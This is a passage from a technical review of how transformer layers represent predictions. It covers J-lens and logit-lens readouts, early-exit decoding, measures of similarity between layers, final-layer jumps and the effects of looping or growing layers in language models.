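A word can also be readable in the stream without playing any part in the answer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested this in *MicroLens* on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using a J-lens published by other researchers. In questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the J-lens could read "Texas" both at the city's name and at the position where the model answers. Swapping the state or country for another in the stream at the city's name changed the answer to match in 92–98% of cases,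 but the model did not use the state or country that was readable at the answer position.

The swaps work by changing one component of the stream. Let $d_o$ and $d_n$ be unit vectors for the old and new words. The edited state is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|x \cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the new word. The logit lens and the J-lens give different directions for the same word $v$. With $u_v$ for the word's row of the unembedding, they are $u_v$ and $J_i^{\top} u_v$, scaled to unit length. In the middle of Gemma 3 4B these point almost at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20.

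Each direction worked better on a different task. Zahedi and colleagues first swapped one country for another at the country's name, for example "France" for "Japan", so that the model should answer "Tokyo". At layer 20, the J-lens direction succeeded for 73% of country pairs and the logit-lens direction for 2%. When they instead pushed the last token's state directly towards a chosen answer, the logit-lens direction worked for at least 90% of prompts from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30. A vector added along $u_v$ apparently reaches the unembedding through the residual stream with little interference, so the final layer's format is usable in early layers even though the model represents its own concepts differently there.

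The J-lens misses some of what the residual stream contains. On antonyms and English–French translation, its swaps succeeded for at most 1% of pairs, although replacing the whole state with one from a prompt containing the new word worked for 80–88%. The word was in the stream, but the J-lens ranked it low. Words with more dictionary senses ranked lower, which Zahedi and colleagues attribute to averaging over contexts, because the effect of a word such as "flat" varies more with context than that of a name. The J-lens also covers only single tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues saw "phot" where the concept was photosynthesis. When the correct answer was visible at all, Zahedi and colleagues found that it appeared in the J-lens a layer or two before the logit lens, which supports Gurnee and colleagues' result on a model from another company.

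| Readout | Map applied to the state | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | The state already has the final layer's format | Shows noise or the input token |
| Tuned lens | $A_i x + b_i$, fitted to the model's output | One affine map per layer suits all texts | Gives the final answer before the model has computed it |
| J-lens | $J_i x$, calculated from derivatives | Later layers respond roughly linearly, and similarly across texts | Misses words with several tokens or many senses |

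### Stopping early

In early exit, a practical use of readouts, the model stops at an intermediate layer and gives the readout as its answer. For a single token, this is the same as the logit lens. In a longer text, errors accumulate as they do after layers are removed. Also, if a token stops at layer 20, its position has no keys or values from layer 21 upwards for later tokens to attend to, so the system has to supply them.

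Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much ordinary models could save. They compared each layer's scores over the vocabulary with the final layer's, using cosine similarity, and stopped at a layer when the similarity passed a threshold. No real system could do this, because it requires the final scores in advance. For each model they report the largest saving that kept the loss of accuracy within about five percentage points:

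| Model | MMLU, full depth to early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K, full depth to early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% to 38% | 4.69% | 21% to 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% to 52% | 0.18% | 37% to 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% to 73% | 0.32% | 85% to 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% to 24% | 0% | 53% to 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% to 39% | 0.10% | 54% to 51% | 0.62% |
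| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% to 69% | 7.26% | 61% to 57% | 4.48% |

Llama 2 7B could skip an average of 1.5 of its 32 layers on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B could skip about one layer for every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations are less suited to early exit because their training leaves less redundancy between layers. The Llama figures fit this conclusion, but GPT-OSS 20B, released in 2025, did best of all, so the trend is not uniform.

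These savings are not a true upper limit, although Wei and colleagues present them as one. Their models always chose the top-ranked token, so a perfect oracle could stop whenever the readout's top token matched the final one, without changing the model's choice. Cosine similarity is a poor substitute because it depends on the scores of many thousands of tokens that the model would never choose. In GPT-OSS 20B, it was high from early layers on, even though the ten top-ranked tokens kept changing. The test also used only 100 questions per benchmark, so a five-point loss is about one standard error.

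Stopping a model at a fixed layer is a more direct test. In *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3 8B after layer 23 of 36 on 231 questions with a fixed list of permitted answers. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 36.8%, below the 48.1% that Qwen3 0.6B, a model with less than a tenth of the parameters, scored on its own.

Much of what the model needed was nevertheless in the stream after layer 23. Guan and colleagues trained a map from that state into Qwen3 0.6B and let the small model's last 13 layers finish the job:

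| What follows layer 23 of Qwen3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The unembedding | 36.8% |
| The last 13 layers of Qwen3 0.6B, after a learned map | 64.5% |
| Its own last 13 layers | 70.6% |

The borrowed layers do some computation of their own, so not all of the difference between the first two rows comes from better reading. But the combination beat the small model alone by 16 points, and that advantage must come from the large model's first 23 layers.

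Guan and colleagues then trained a small controller to choose at each layer, from 23 onwards, between continuing, exiting with the plain readout, and switching to the small model, which worked better than the readout. The controller matched the full model's accuracy and cut the average response time by 15%. It switched on 219 of the 231 questions and exited on only 12.

*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap on older models, LLaMA 7B and Vicuna 7B. Its readout uses the text's start token along with the state. On ARC's science questions, it reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the logit lens's accuracy only began to rise at layer 21. Over three benchmarks and both models, it averaged 68.4% at its best layer, versus 25.2% for the plain readout at the same layer. Accuracy at an early exit can therefore be low because the readout fails to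 extract an answer, as well as because the model hasn't computed one yet.

Stopping at an earlier layer can even improve accuracy. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about families and asked how two of the people were related. On stories that required ten steps, readouts from the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning were up to 50% accurate, compared with 10% at the last layer. The last layer often produced a blank line to fill in instead of a word, and the researchers suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model. The improvement resembles the gains from skipping and repeating layers that turned out to come from fixing the answer format.

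All these models learned to produce an answer only at the last layer. A model can instead learn to produce one at every layer, if its training loss includes every readout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lambda_i\,\ell(W x_{i+1}, y)$$

Here $W$ is one readout matrix shared by all layers, $y$ is the correct output, $\ell$ measures the error and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of each layer. Wang and colleagues compared training with this loss to ordinary training in small residual networks that learned eight mathematical surfaces. Training with this loss gave a lower squared error on all eight. The smallest difference was 0.0009 against 0.0010, and the largest was a factor of 13. On one surface, the readout was nearly perfect by the third layer.

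Wang and colleagues also prove that a sequence of layers exists in which the error never rises. The proof is simple, since any layer can add nothing and leave the error unchanged, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training finds such a sequence. For language models, Wei and colleagues note that early exit without retraining either loses accuracy or happens so late that it saves little computation. Retraining can fix this, but it requires more computation and changes the model's behaviour.

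## Whether middle layers approximate the final layer

The logit lens reads a middle state as if it were a rough version of the final one. Whether that is justified depends on what "a rough version" means. Write $m$ for the residual stream after a middle layer and $z$ for the final state at the same token position. Someone who says that $m$ approximates $z$ could mean any of four things:

- The same directions carry the same meaning in $m$ and $z$.
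- The angle between $m$ and $z$ is small.
- The unembedding gives the same prediction for both.
- One simple map, the same for every text, turns $m$ into roughly $z$.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, even in a model whose residual stream holds only two numbers. Suppose the first number is the score for "cat", the second is the score for "dog", and the final state is $z = (3, 1)$, which predicts "cat".

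| Middle state | Cosine with $z$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 0.87 | dog |
| (1, −5) | −0.12 | cat |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | dog |

The state (1, 1.1) is close to $z$ but predicts the wrong word, while (1, −5) is far from $z$ but predicts the right one. The state (−1, 3) is $z$ turned by 90 degrees. If every middle state is its final state turned in this way, a single rotation recovers all the final states, even though the middle and final states differ in their directions, angle and prediction.

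### How close the states are

Sun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the states at every pair of layers in Llama 2. In the 13B model, the 40 layers fell into four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two. The 7B model had a similar middle group, followed by two layers that differed from it. Even distant layers within the middle group had similar states, such as the fourth layer from the bottom and the fourth from the top.

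They found the same division in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 LAMBADA passages. The last group was a single layer in every model size. In both families, then, the middle layers are close to one another but not to the final state.

Adjacent layers are similar partly because of the architecture. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in OPT models, the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after an addition was close to 1, because the stream was much longer than the update. The update had a cosine similarity close to 0 with the stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that the similarity of adjacent layers also rises with model size.

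Small changes between neighbouring layers can add up to a large change in direction over many layers. If every update is 10% as long as the stream and at right angles to all earlier states, neighbouring states have a cosine of 0.995, and states 20 layers apart have a cosine of 0.90. With updates 30% as long, the cosines are 0.96 and 0.42. Only a comparison between distant layers, like the one in Llama 2, can show that states remain similar across all the middle layers.

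### How a shared component misleads

A high cosine similarity between the vectors at two layers can be misleading. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without the 10 they share, they are at right angles. If the 10 is the same for every text, it carries no information about the text, so the high cosine doesn't show whether the two layers hold similar information.

Trained models do have shared components of this kind. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) measured the average cosine between states from different texts, which should be near zero if the states shared nothing. The average was above zero at every layer of four GPT-2 models and substantial in GPT-J 6B and GPT-NeoX 20B. It was much lower in Llama 2 7B and 13B, so this problem probably affects the cosine matrices for Llama 2 less than it would affect similar ones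 for GPT-2.

A few extreme values, called massive activations, can have the same effect. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four of them among the approximately 40,000 values in a hidden state of Llama 2 7B, but they were often several orders of magnitude larger than the median. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once a token's state has a massive activation, it keeps nearly the same length and direction through the later middle layers. Its direction also hardly varies from one text to another.

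Tokens with massive activations can inflate the average cosine similarity between layers, and the size of the effect depends on how the average is taken. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and one has a state vector 100 times as long as the others that doesn't change between two layers. The other nine states each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 between those layers. Averaging the ten cosines gives 0.55, but joining the ten states into one vector per layer and taking the cosine of the two vectors gives more than 0.999. A simple control is to subtract each layer's average state and leave out tokens with massive activations before computing the cosines.

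### Blocks of similar layers

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids some of these problems. It asks whether two layers arrange a set of texts in the same way. Let each row of $X$ be one text's state at one layer, and each row of $Y$ the same text's state at another. After subtracting the mean of every column,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

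where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if texts that are similar at one layer are similar to the same degree at the other, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

Lad and colleagues measured the similarity between layers with a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, using the state at the last token of passages from the Pile. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models, the layers formed blocks, with higher similarity within a block than between blocks. If the state moved steadily toward its final value, similarity would fall gradually with the distance between layers, so the blocks count against the simplest version of iterative inference.

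Rotation doesn't affect CKA. If the model rotated every state by 90 degrees between two layers, their CKA would be 1, but the cosine similarity between each state before and after the rotation would be 0. High CKA therefore can't show that two layers use the same directions or that one layer could process the other's output correctly.

### Whether the directions match

A low cosine between two layers' states can arise when the final layer adds a large update within the same representation space, though Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign that the layers have separate spaces. In the two-number model, the cosine between (1, 1.1) and (1, −5) is about −0.6, even though the first number stands for "cat" and the second for "dog" in both states.

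A better test is to check whether individual directions appear at several layers. A sparse autoencoder describes each state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* used one dictionary for all the layers of a model. Across ten million tokens, many of the directions were active at several layers. Within a single prompt, however, far more of them were active at only one layer. The layers seem to share many of their directions, but which of these are active in the stream changes with depth.

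The middle layers' representations match the final layer's only weakly. In the middle of Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens and logit-lens directions for the same word were almost at right angles, as described earlier. Models tolerate skipped and reordered layers, but this supports a common code only within the middle, since those experiments mostly left the last layers in place.

### The jump at the last layer

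Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how sharply the stream turns at the end of a model. They define the displacement at layer $i$ as

$$\Psi_i = \frac{1 - \cos(x_i, x_{i+1})}{2}$$

A layer's displacement, averaged over tokens, is half its Block Influence score, so a turn of 90 degrees gives a displacement of 0.5. The jump rate is 100 times the rise in displacement from the second-to-last layer to the last, or zero if displacement doesn't rise. A broader version adds up the rises over the last two or three layers.

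Shibata and colleagues tested eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 LAMBADA passages. Displacement in the middle layers was mostly below 0.1, while jump rates at the last layer ranged from 0.48 to 22.2. A rate of 22.2 means that the cosine across the last layer is 0.44 lower than across the layer before it. They conclude that every model jumps at the final layer. But in the model with the rate of 0.48, the rate rises to 12.7 when the second-to-last layer is included, so its jump came one layer earlier.

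The jump also grows during training. In Pythia 12B, the rate rose from 1.1 a fifth of the way through training to 10.0 at the end, and in OLMo 7B from 4.9 to 10.3. The number of training steps seems to affect the rate independently of the amount of text. Of two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the one trained in 20,000 steps had a jump rate of 1.9, and the one trained in 200,000 steps had a rate of 7.2. Training evidently doesn't make the middle states more similar to the final one, at least in direction.

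A large turn in the residual stream need not change the prediction. LayerSkip, one of the eight models, learned to predict the next token from every layer and still had a large displacement at the end. A single large update can raise the score of a token that is already leading, or change parts of the stream that barely affect the ranking. Predictions therefore have to be tested separately from displacement.

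### When the predictions converge

Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to read next-token predictions from the layers of several models on text from the Pile. These predictions had high entropy through the first half of the layers. From around the midpoint, both their entropy and their KL divergence from the final output fell steadily. The fall was steeper and smoother in GPT-2 and the newer Phi models than in Pythia, and in some models it sped up near the end.

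One sentence in "The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs" says that the KL divergence is low throughout the early and middle layers. That conflicts with the later fall, and it is hard to square with the high entropy. If a readout gives all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, its divergence from the final distribution $P$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log V - H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$. With 50,000 tokens and a final entropy of 3, the divergence is 7.8, which is very high. The sentence is most likely a slip.

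*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives figures for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. They show how often each lens ranked the token that actually came next at the top:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 12 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Halfway through the model, even the tuned lens was right less than half as often as the final output. Some of its correct predictions in early layers may also require little understanding of the text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens's top predictions in these layers were mostly very common tokens, which are often right simply because they are common. The logit lens mostly gave rarer tokens there, probably because it can't decode early states properly.

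The depth at which an answer becomes readable also depends on the task. Curth and colleagues tested models from five series, with up to 14 billion parameters, on their family stories. The answer was always one of 14 words, such as "aunt" or "grandson". In every model, the logit lens gave these words a very high combined probability at some layer about two-thirds of the way through. This shows that the stream held the right kind of answer by then, but not necessarily the right answer.

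In several larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they did poorly on the task, so there was little to compare. The same middle layer can therefore be closer to the final prediction on an easy question than on a hard one.

### A decision layer

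On multiple-choice questions, the answer can appear quite suddenly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, ranked the answer letters at each layer with the logit lens. Let $\bar{r}_i$ be the average rank, after layer $i$, of the letter that the model finally chooses. The decision layer is the one with the largest improvement:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left(\bar{r}_{i-1} - \bar{r}_i\right)$$

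They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with four options per question. The table gives accuracy just before the decision layer, just after it, and at the end, for three of the models:

| Model | Decision layer | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 23%, 58%, 61% | 26%, 87%, 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 25%, 45%, 59% | 24%, 63%, 80% |
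| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 32%, 45%, 47% | 30%, 56%, 72% |

By this definition every model has a decision layer, since some layer must improve the rank the most. The informative result is how sharply the rank improves there, which differs greatly between models. In Qwen3 4B on CommonsenseQA, the average rank of the final choice went from 2.42, about what chance would give, to 1.01 in a single layer. In Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, it went only from 2.72 to 1.97, so the final choice was still ranked about second on average, and the later layers added another 14 points of accuracy.

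The layer can also vary with the questions. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Further training on the benchmarks did not move it, and neither did using three or five answer options.

The sudden rise may mark the layer where the answer becomes readable rather than where the model works it out. The change was sharper with letters or ordinary numerals as labels than with Roman numerals, which suggests that it is related to turning a choice into a symbol. Guan and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 8B also support this interpretation, because the last layers of a smaller model recovered many answers that the plain readout missed. The decision layer in Qwen3 4B may also correspond to the boundary that Westerhoff and colleagues found at layer 25 of Qwen3 8B.

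### Correct answers that disappear

Later layers sometimes turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, which would be rare if layers only refined an estimate. In the 12-layer model, the tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some depth for 47% of tokens, but the final output did so for only 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, the correct token ranked first at an earlier depth but not in the final output. Some of these early predictions were correct by chance, which is more likely with 13 readouts per token.

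The last layers also change predictions in a more regular way. In Curth and colleagues' stories, the combined probability of the family words dipped at the end of almost every model, and the entropy rose again. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers make the model less overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on SuperGPQA fell from 41% at the decision layer to 32% at the output, although with 100 questions the difference is not much larger than chance could produce.

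Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models how often a letter occurs in a word. The questions were split equally among answers of 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet the researchers report that simple classifiers could read the count from early and middle layers. They trace the failure to a few parts of the last two layers, mostly MLPs, which lower the score of the correct count.

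The evidence that late layers lower the correct answer's score comes partly from activation patching. The researchers ran a model on a question with a changed word or letter and replaced one component's output with its output on the original question. If this moved the prediction away from the original answer, the component had been lowering that answer's score. They kept only questions on which the model already leaned towards the correct count, so the test provides less evidence about questions the model gets wrong.

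Some of the suppression also has a simpler explanation. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly every question. A late layer that always pushes towards "1" will lower the correct answer's score on the two-thirds of questions with another answer, whether or not the model has counted anything. A classifier that can read a count from the stream shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that the model has used it to reach an answer. The result is good evidence that middle states can hold information that the output doesn't use, but weaker evidence that the model computed the answer and then suppressed it.

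### Whether a simple map is enough

A middle state could hold the whole prediction in a format that the unembedding can't decode. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. Halfway through the 12-layer model, the gap between the logit lens's accuracy and the final accuracy was 30.4 points, and the tuned lens closed only a quarter of it. It closed about two-fifths of the gap after layer 9 and nearly two-thirds after layer 11. A tuned lens can also predict what later layers will add, so even these figures may overstate how much of the gap is due to format.

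Simple maps work well between neighbouring layers, but this is weak evidence that a simple map would work from a middle layer to the final one. If a layer adds only a small update, copying its input approximates its output well, but the errors build up over many layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite a 2024 study by Din and colleagues that used linear maps to shorten the computation in GPT-2. The method saved 13.8% of the layers, which would be fewer than two layers in a 12-layer model.

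A map applied to one position at a time can't supply information that attention hasn't yet moved to that position. Suppose the answer depends on a name near the start of a story, and attention copies the relevant fact to the last token only at layer 20. The last token's state at layer 15 doesn't contain that fact, so no matrix can recover it from that state. Curth and colleagues tested when such transfers happen by replacing one token's state with its state from a story with a different relation. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain of relations was longer, so the depth at which a map could work depends on the question.

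### What the middle layers contain

Middle states can also hold more information in an easily usable form than the final state. Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the word-in-context task, which is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The pattern held across model families and sizes.

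Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested whole texts instead of single words. They used each layer's states as embeddings (vectors that represent a text) in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with an average gain between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often around the middle.

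Some intermediate layer could beat the last layer on most tasks by chance alone. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good and their scores varied at random, the last layer would score highest on only about one task in 32. The size of the average gain is better evidence, because random variation would mostly cancel over 32 tasks.

Later studies agree that the final layer is often not the best, but disagree about which layer is. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. In every Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 model tested, the normalised stream entering the MLP of some intermediate layer beat the final layer, and the best depth averaged 60% of the way through the model. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found that scores rose at first, fell in an intermediate region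 and recovered near the top, typically peaking in the last few layers.

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) show that how a layer is read can matter as much as which layer is read, which explains part of the disagreement. They studied 25 models with up to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets. When they averaged the states of all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs. When they used only the token that BERT-like models reserve for summarising a text, the best layer was in the last third in 67% of runs.

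In their 383 comparisons with encoders (models in the style of BERT), the best layer beat the last by an average of only three percentage points. The last layer was the best in 23.5% of cases, compared with about 8% for a random choice from 12 layers, so it is a poor default but far from the worst. Decoders, which generate text, were used only in the multiple-choice tests, so these figures are less relevant to Llama or GPT-2.

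### Why richer content matters

If a probe for word meaning is most accurate in the middle layers, then a middle state $m$ is not just a rough version of the final state $z$. If it were, we could write $m = z + \text{noise}$, and adding noise to a vector doesn't make a word's meaning easier to read from it. The probe would then do at least as well on the final state as on the middle one, apart from small effects of limited training data.

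The final state may still contain the information. In "The river bank was" and "The robbed bank was", "bank" has different senses but is followed by the same token. Suppose the residual stream at "bank" has two numbers, the first representing the sense of "bank" and the second the score of "was" as the next token. The middle states might be (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), which are 127 degrees apart. If later layers raise the score of "was" to 5, the final states are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which are only 23 degrees apart. The first number hasn't changed, but it is a much smaller part of each state, so the two states look nearly alike when compared by cosine similarity.

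A middle state may still contain a rough prediction, but this evidence shows that it must contain something else too. The two kinds of content may be complementary, as Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*. They report that combining several selected layers gave better results than standard methods that use the last layer or a simple mixture of layers, which would be surprising if the other layers were only worse copies of the last layer.

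### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues combine these observations into a sequence of four stages:

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join word fragments and neighbouring words into units |
| Feature engineering | Up to the midpoint | Build up features such as the meaning of a word in context |
| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint | Turn the features into candidates for the next token |
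| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove unlikely candidates and adjust confidence |

Attention patterns in early layers are evidence for detokenization. Heads there focus mostly on nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the first parts of a split word to its last part. The word-in-context probes are evidence for feature engineering because they improve while the readouts get only slightly closer to the output.

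To study the two later stages, the researchers looked at individual MLP neurons. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth, where the KL divergence falls fastest. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In a small test, probes on groups of prediction neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" more accurately than single neurons did, and sometimes more accurately than the model's own top prediction.

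These are correlations, and the result of the direct test of sharpening has another possible explanation. Lad and colleagues ran each of five consecutive layers in the second half of a model twice, and the output's entropy fell. They take this as a sign that late layers sharpen the distribution. But if late updates increase the top token's lead, adding them twice will increase it further and lower the entropy, whatever their normal purpose. In the family stories, entropy rose in the last layers of many of the same model families, which also fits poorly with sharpening. The final stage may sharpen some predictions and soften others.

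Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and note that single tokens may follow different paths. But if the first two stages build features over the first half of the model's layers, a state from that half mostly contains features that later layers use to make a prediction, rather than an early version of the prediction itself.

### Which of the four claims hold

| Claim | In the middle of the model | Closer to the end |
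|---|---|---|
| Same directions | Largely among middle layers, but only weakly between them and the final layer in Gemma 3 4B | The match improves but is still partial at layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B |
| Small angle | Not in Llama 2 or Pythia, where the last one or two layers stand apart | Fails at the last layer or the one before in the eight models with measured jumps |
| Same prediction | Mostly not, in GPT-2, Pythia and the other families tested on ordinary text | Often from about two-thirds of the depth when only a few answers are possible, earlier on easy questions in some larger models |
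| Simple map | Recovers a small part of the missing accuracy in a 12-layer model | Nearly sufficient one layer before the end of the same model |

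## How training changes a model's tolerance of rearranged layers

All the transformers in these experiments have a residual stream, but they differ greatly in how well they work with missing or misplaced layers. Gromov and colleagues could remove about half the layers of the Llama 2 models before MMLU scores collapsed, but only about a fifth of the layers of the Qwen models. A residual stream carries information past a missing layer, but the remaining layers may not be able to use it.

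Training may also help explain why some models tolerate rearranged layers better than others. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same, while some other models' predictions became much worse. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero at each training step, and EleutherAI trained Pythia without it. A layer that often receives incomplete input may learn to depend less on any one earlier update. But the two families also learned from different text, and Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of dropout. RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which differ in how well they tolerate losing their top layers, also had different training tasks. A cleaner test would compare models with the same architecture and data but different training methods.

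### Why deep layers may have little to do

The position of the normalisation may explain why later layers are easy to skip. *The Curse of Depth* (Wenfang Sun et al., 2025) argues that the later layers of pre-norm models contribute much less than the earlier ones. As the residual stream grows, the Jacobians $J_c$ of later layers shrink, and the identity comes to dominate the factor $(I + J_c)$ by which a layer passes on changes in its input. These layers then do little more than copy their input, so skipping them has little effect.

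Their remedy, Layer Norm Scaling, aims to make deeper layers learn more (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026, *From Words to Amino Acids*). Shibata and colleagues describe it as a way to limit the norm of the stream in deep layers, and cite it as evidence that models improve when their middle layers change the stream's direction more. If this is right, removing the middle layers should do more harm in the improved models. Tolerance of skipping would then partly reflect layers that contribute little, and better training could reduce that tolerance.

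### Growing and looping

*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with two alternatives. Its larger models run 24 layers and were trained on about 400 billion tokens.

The first alternative is to grow the model, starting with four layers. At each later stage, the researchers copy four layers from the middle, insert the copies there and let each layer's weights change independently. A 24-layer model takes six stages, and stage $i$ receives $i/21$ of the growing period, so the first stage gets about 5% of the steps and the last about 29%. Because the model is shallower in the early stages, training takes about 80% of the usual computation. The finished model has the same architecture as an ordinary one. The results below are for LIDAS, a version that always copies the four layers at the exact centre.

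The second alternative is to loop the model, so that it runs the same layers several times. A fully looped version runs four layers six times. A partly looped version runs its first four layers once, its middle four layers four times, and its last four layers once.

| Model | Separate layers | Loss on new text | Short reasoning tasks | Damage from swapping a middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% | Smaller |
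| Grown (LIDAS) | 24 | 1.96 | 48.0% | Smaller |
| Partly looped | 12 | 2.05 | 39.9% | Smaller |
| Fully looped | 4 | 2.12 | 33.8% | Considerably larger |

The fully looped model repeats the same four layers, so the first layer has to work on the last layer's output as well as on the embedding. Sharing weights therefore forces the passes to use compatible representations. Yet swapping neighbouring layers did more damage than in the ordinary model. Layers may share a representation and still need to run in sequence, so sensitivity to order doesn't show that they lack one.

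The partly looped model was about as robust as the ordinary one, so the fully looped model's lower robustness probably comes from looping the first and last layers too. In the fully looped model, the same four layers must also prepare the embedding for the middle of the network and the final state for the unembedding. Kapl and colleagues suggest that growing a model from the middle lets it develop separate layers for those jobs.

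Swapping layers was no safer in the grown models than in the ordinary model, but repeating them had a different effect. Repeating a block of four middle layers, without further training, raised the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task by up to a factor of two, but rarely helped the ordinary model. One extra pass through the block gave most of the gain, two usually gave the highest accuracy, and further passes often lowered it.

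Choosing the best block from many inflates such gains, and random guessing scores 10% on the copying task. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the ordinary model gained little in the same tests. Answer format is also unlikely to explain them, since the tasks were multiple choice with five worked examples. It is less clear how far the benefits of growing extend to models of other sizes. At 360 million parameters, LIDAS scored 31.6% on the reasoning tasks, ordinary training 30.0%, and MIDAS, an earlier growing method, 28.4%.

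Growing made the model less tolerant of early exit. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, tuned-lens accuracy levelled off at a later layer in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary model. Their residual streams also grew more slowly, as we would expect from the argument in *The Curse of Depth* for models that make more use of their late layers. The same training method thus made repetition more helpful, left swaps about as harmful as before and made early exit more harmful, so these tolerances don't all change in the same direction.

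### Teaching a model to repeat layers

An ordinary model can also learn to cope with repetition late in training. For the last 15% of the steps, Kapl and colleagues increased the share of maths text to 20% and ran one block of four middle layers twice. They compared this with the same maths text and no repetition:

| Model | GSM8K without repetition | GSM8K with repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 12.6% |
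| Grown (LIDAS) | 13.3% | 17.4% |
| Partly looped | 6.5% | 7.4% |

With about 1,300 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly one point or less, so only the grown model's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Running four extra layers in a 24-layer model also adds about a sixth to the computation in the layers. The training made the ordinary model more tolerant of extra passes on a simple variable-tracking task, where three of them noticeably lowered its score before the training but could slightly improve it afterwards.

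According to Kapl and colleagues, looped models trained with a fixed number of passes often get worse when they run more passes than in training. Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead trained their recurrent-depth model with a varying number of passes, and it made better use of extra examples in the prompt when it ran more passes.

### Training with layers missing

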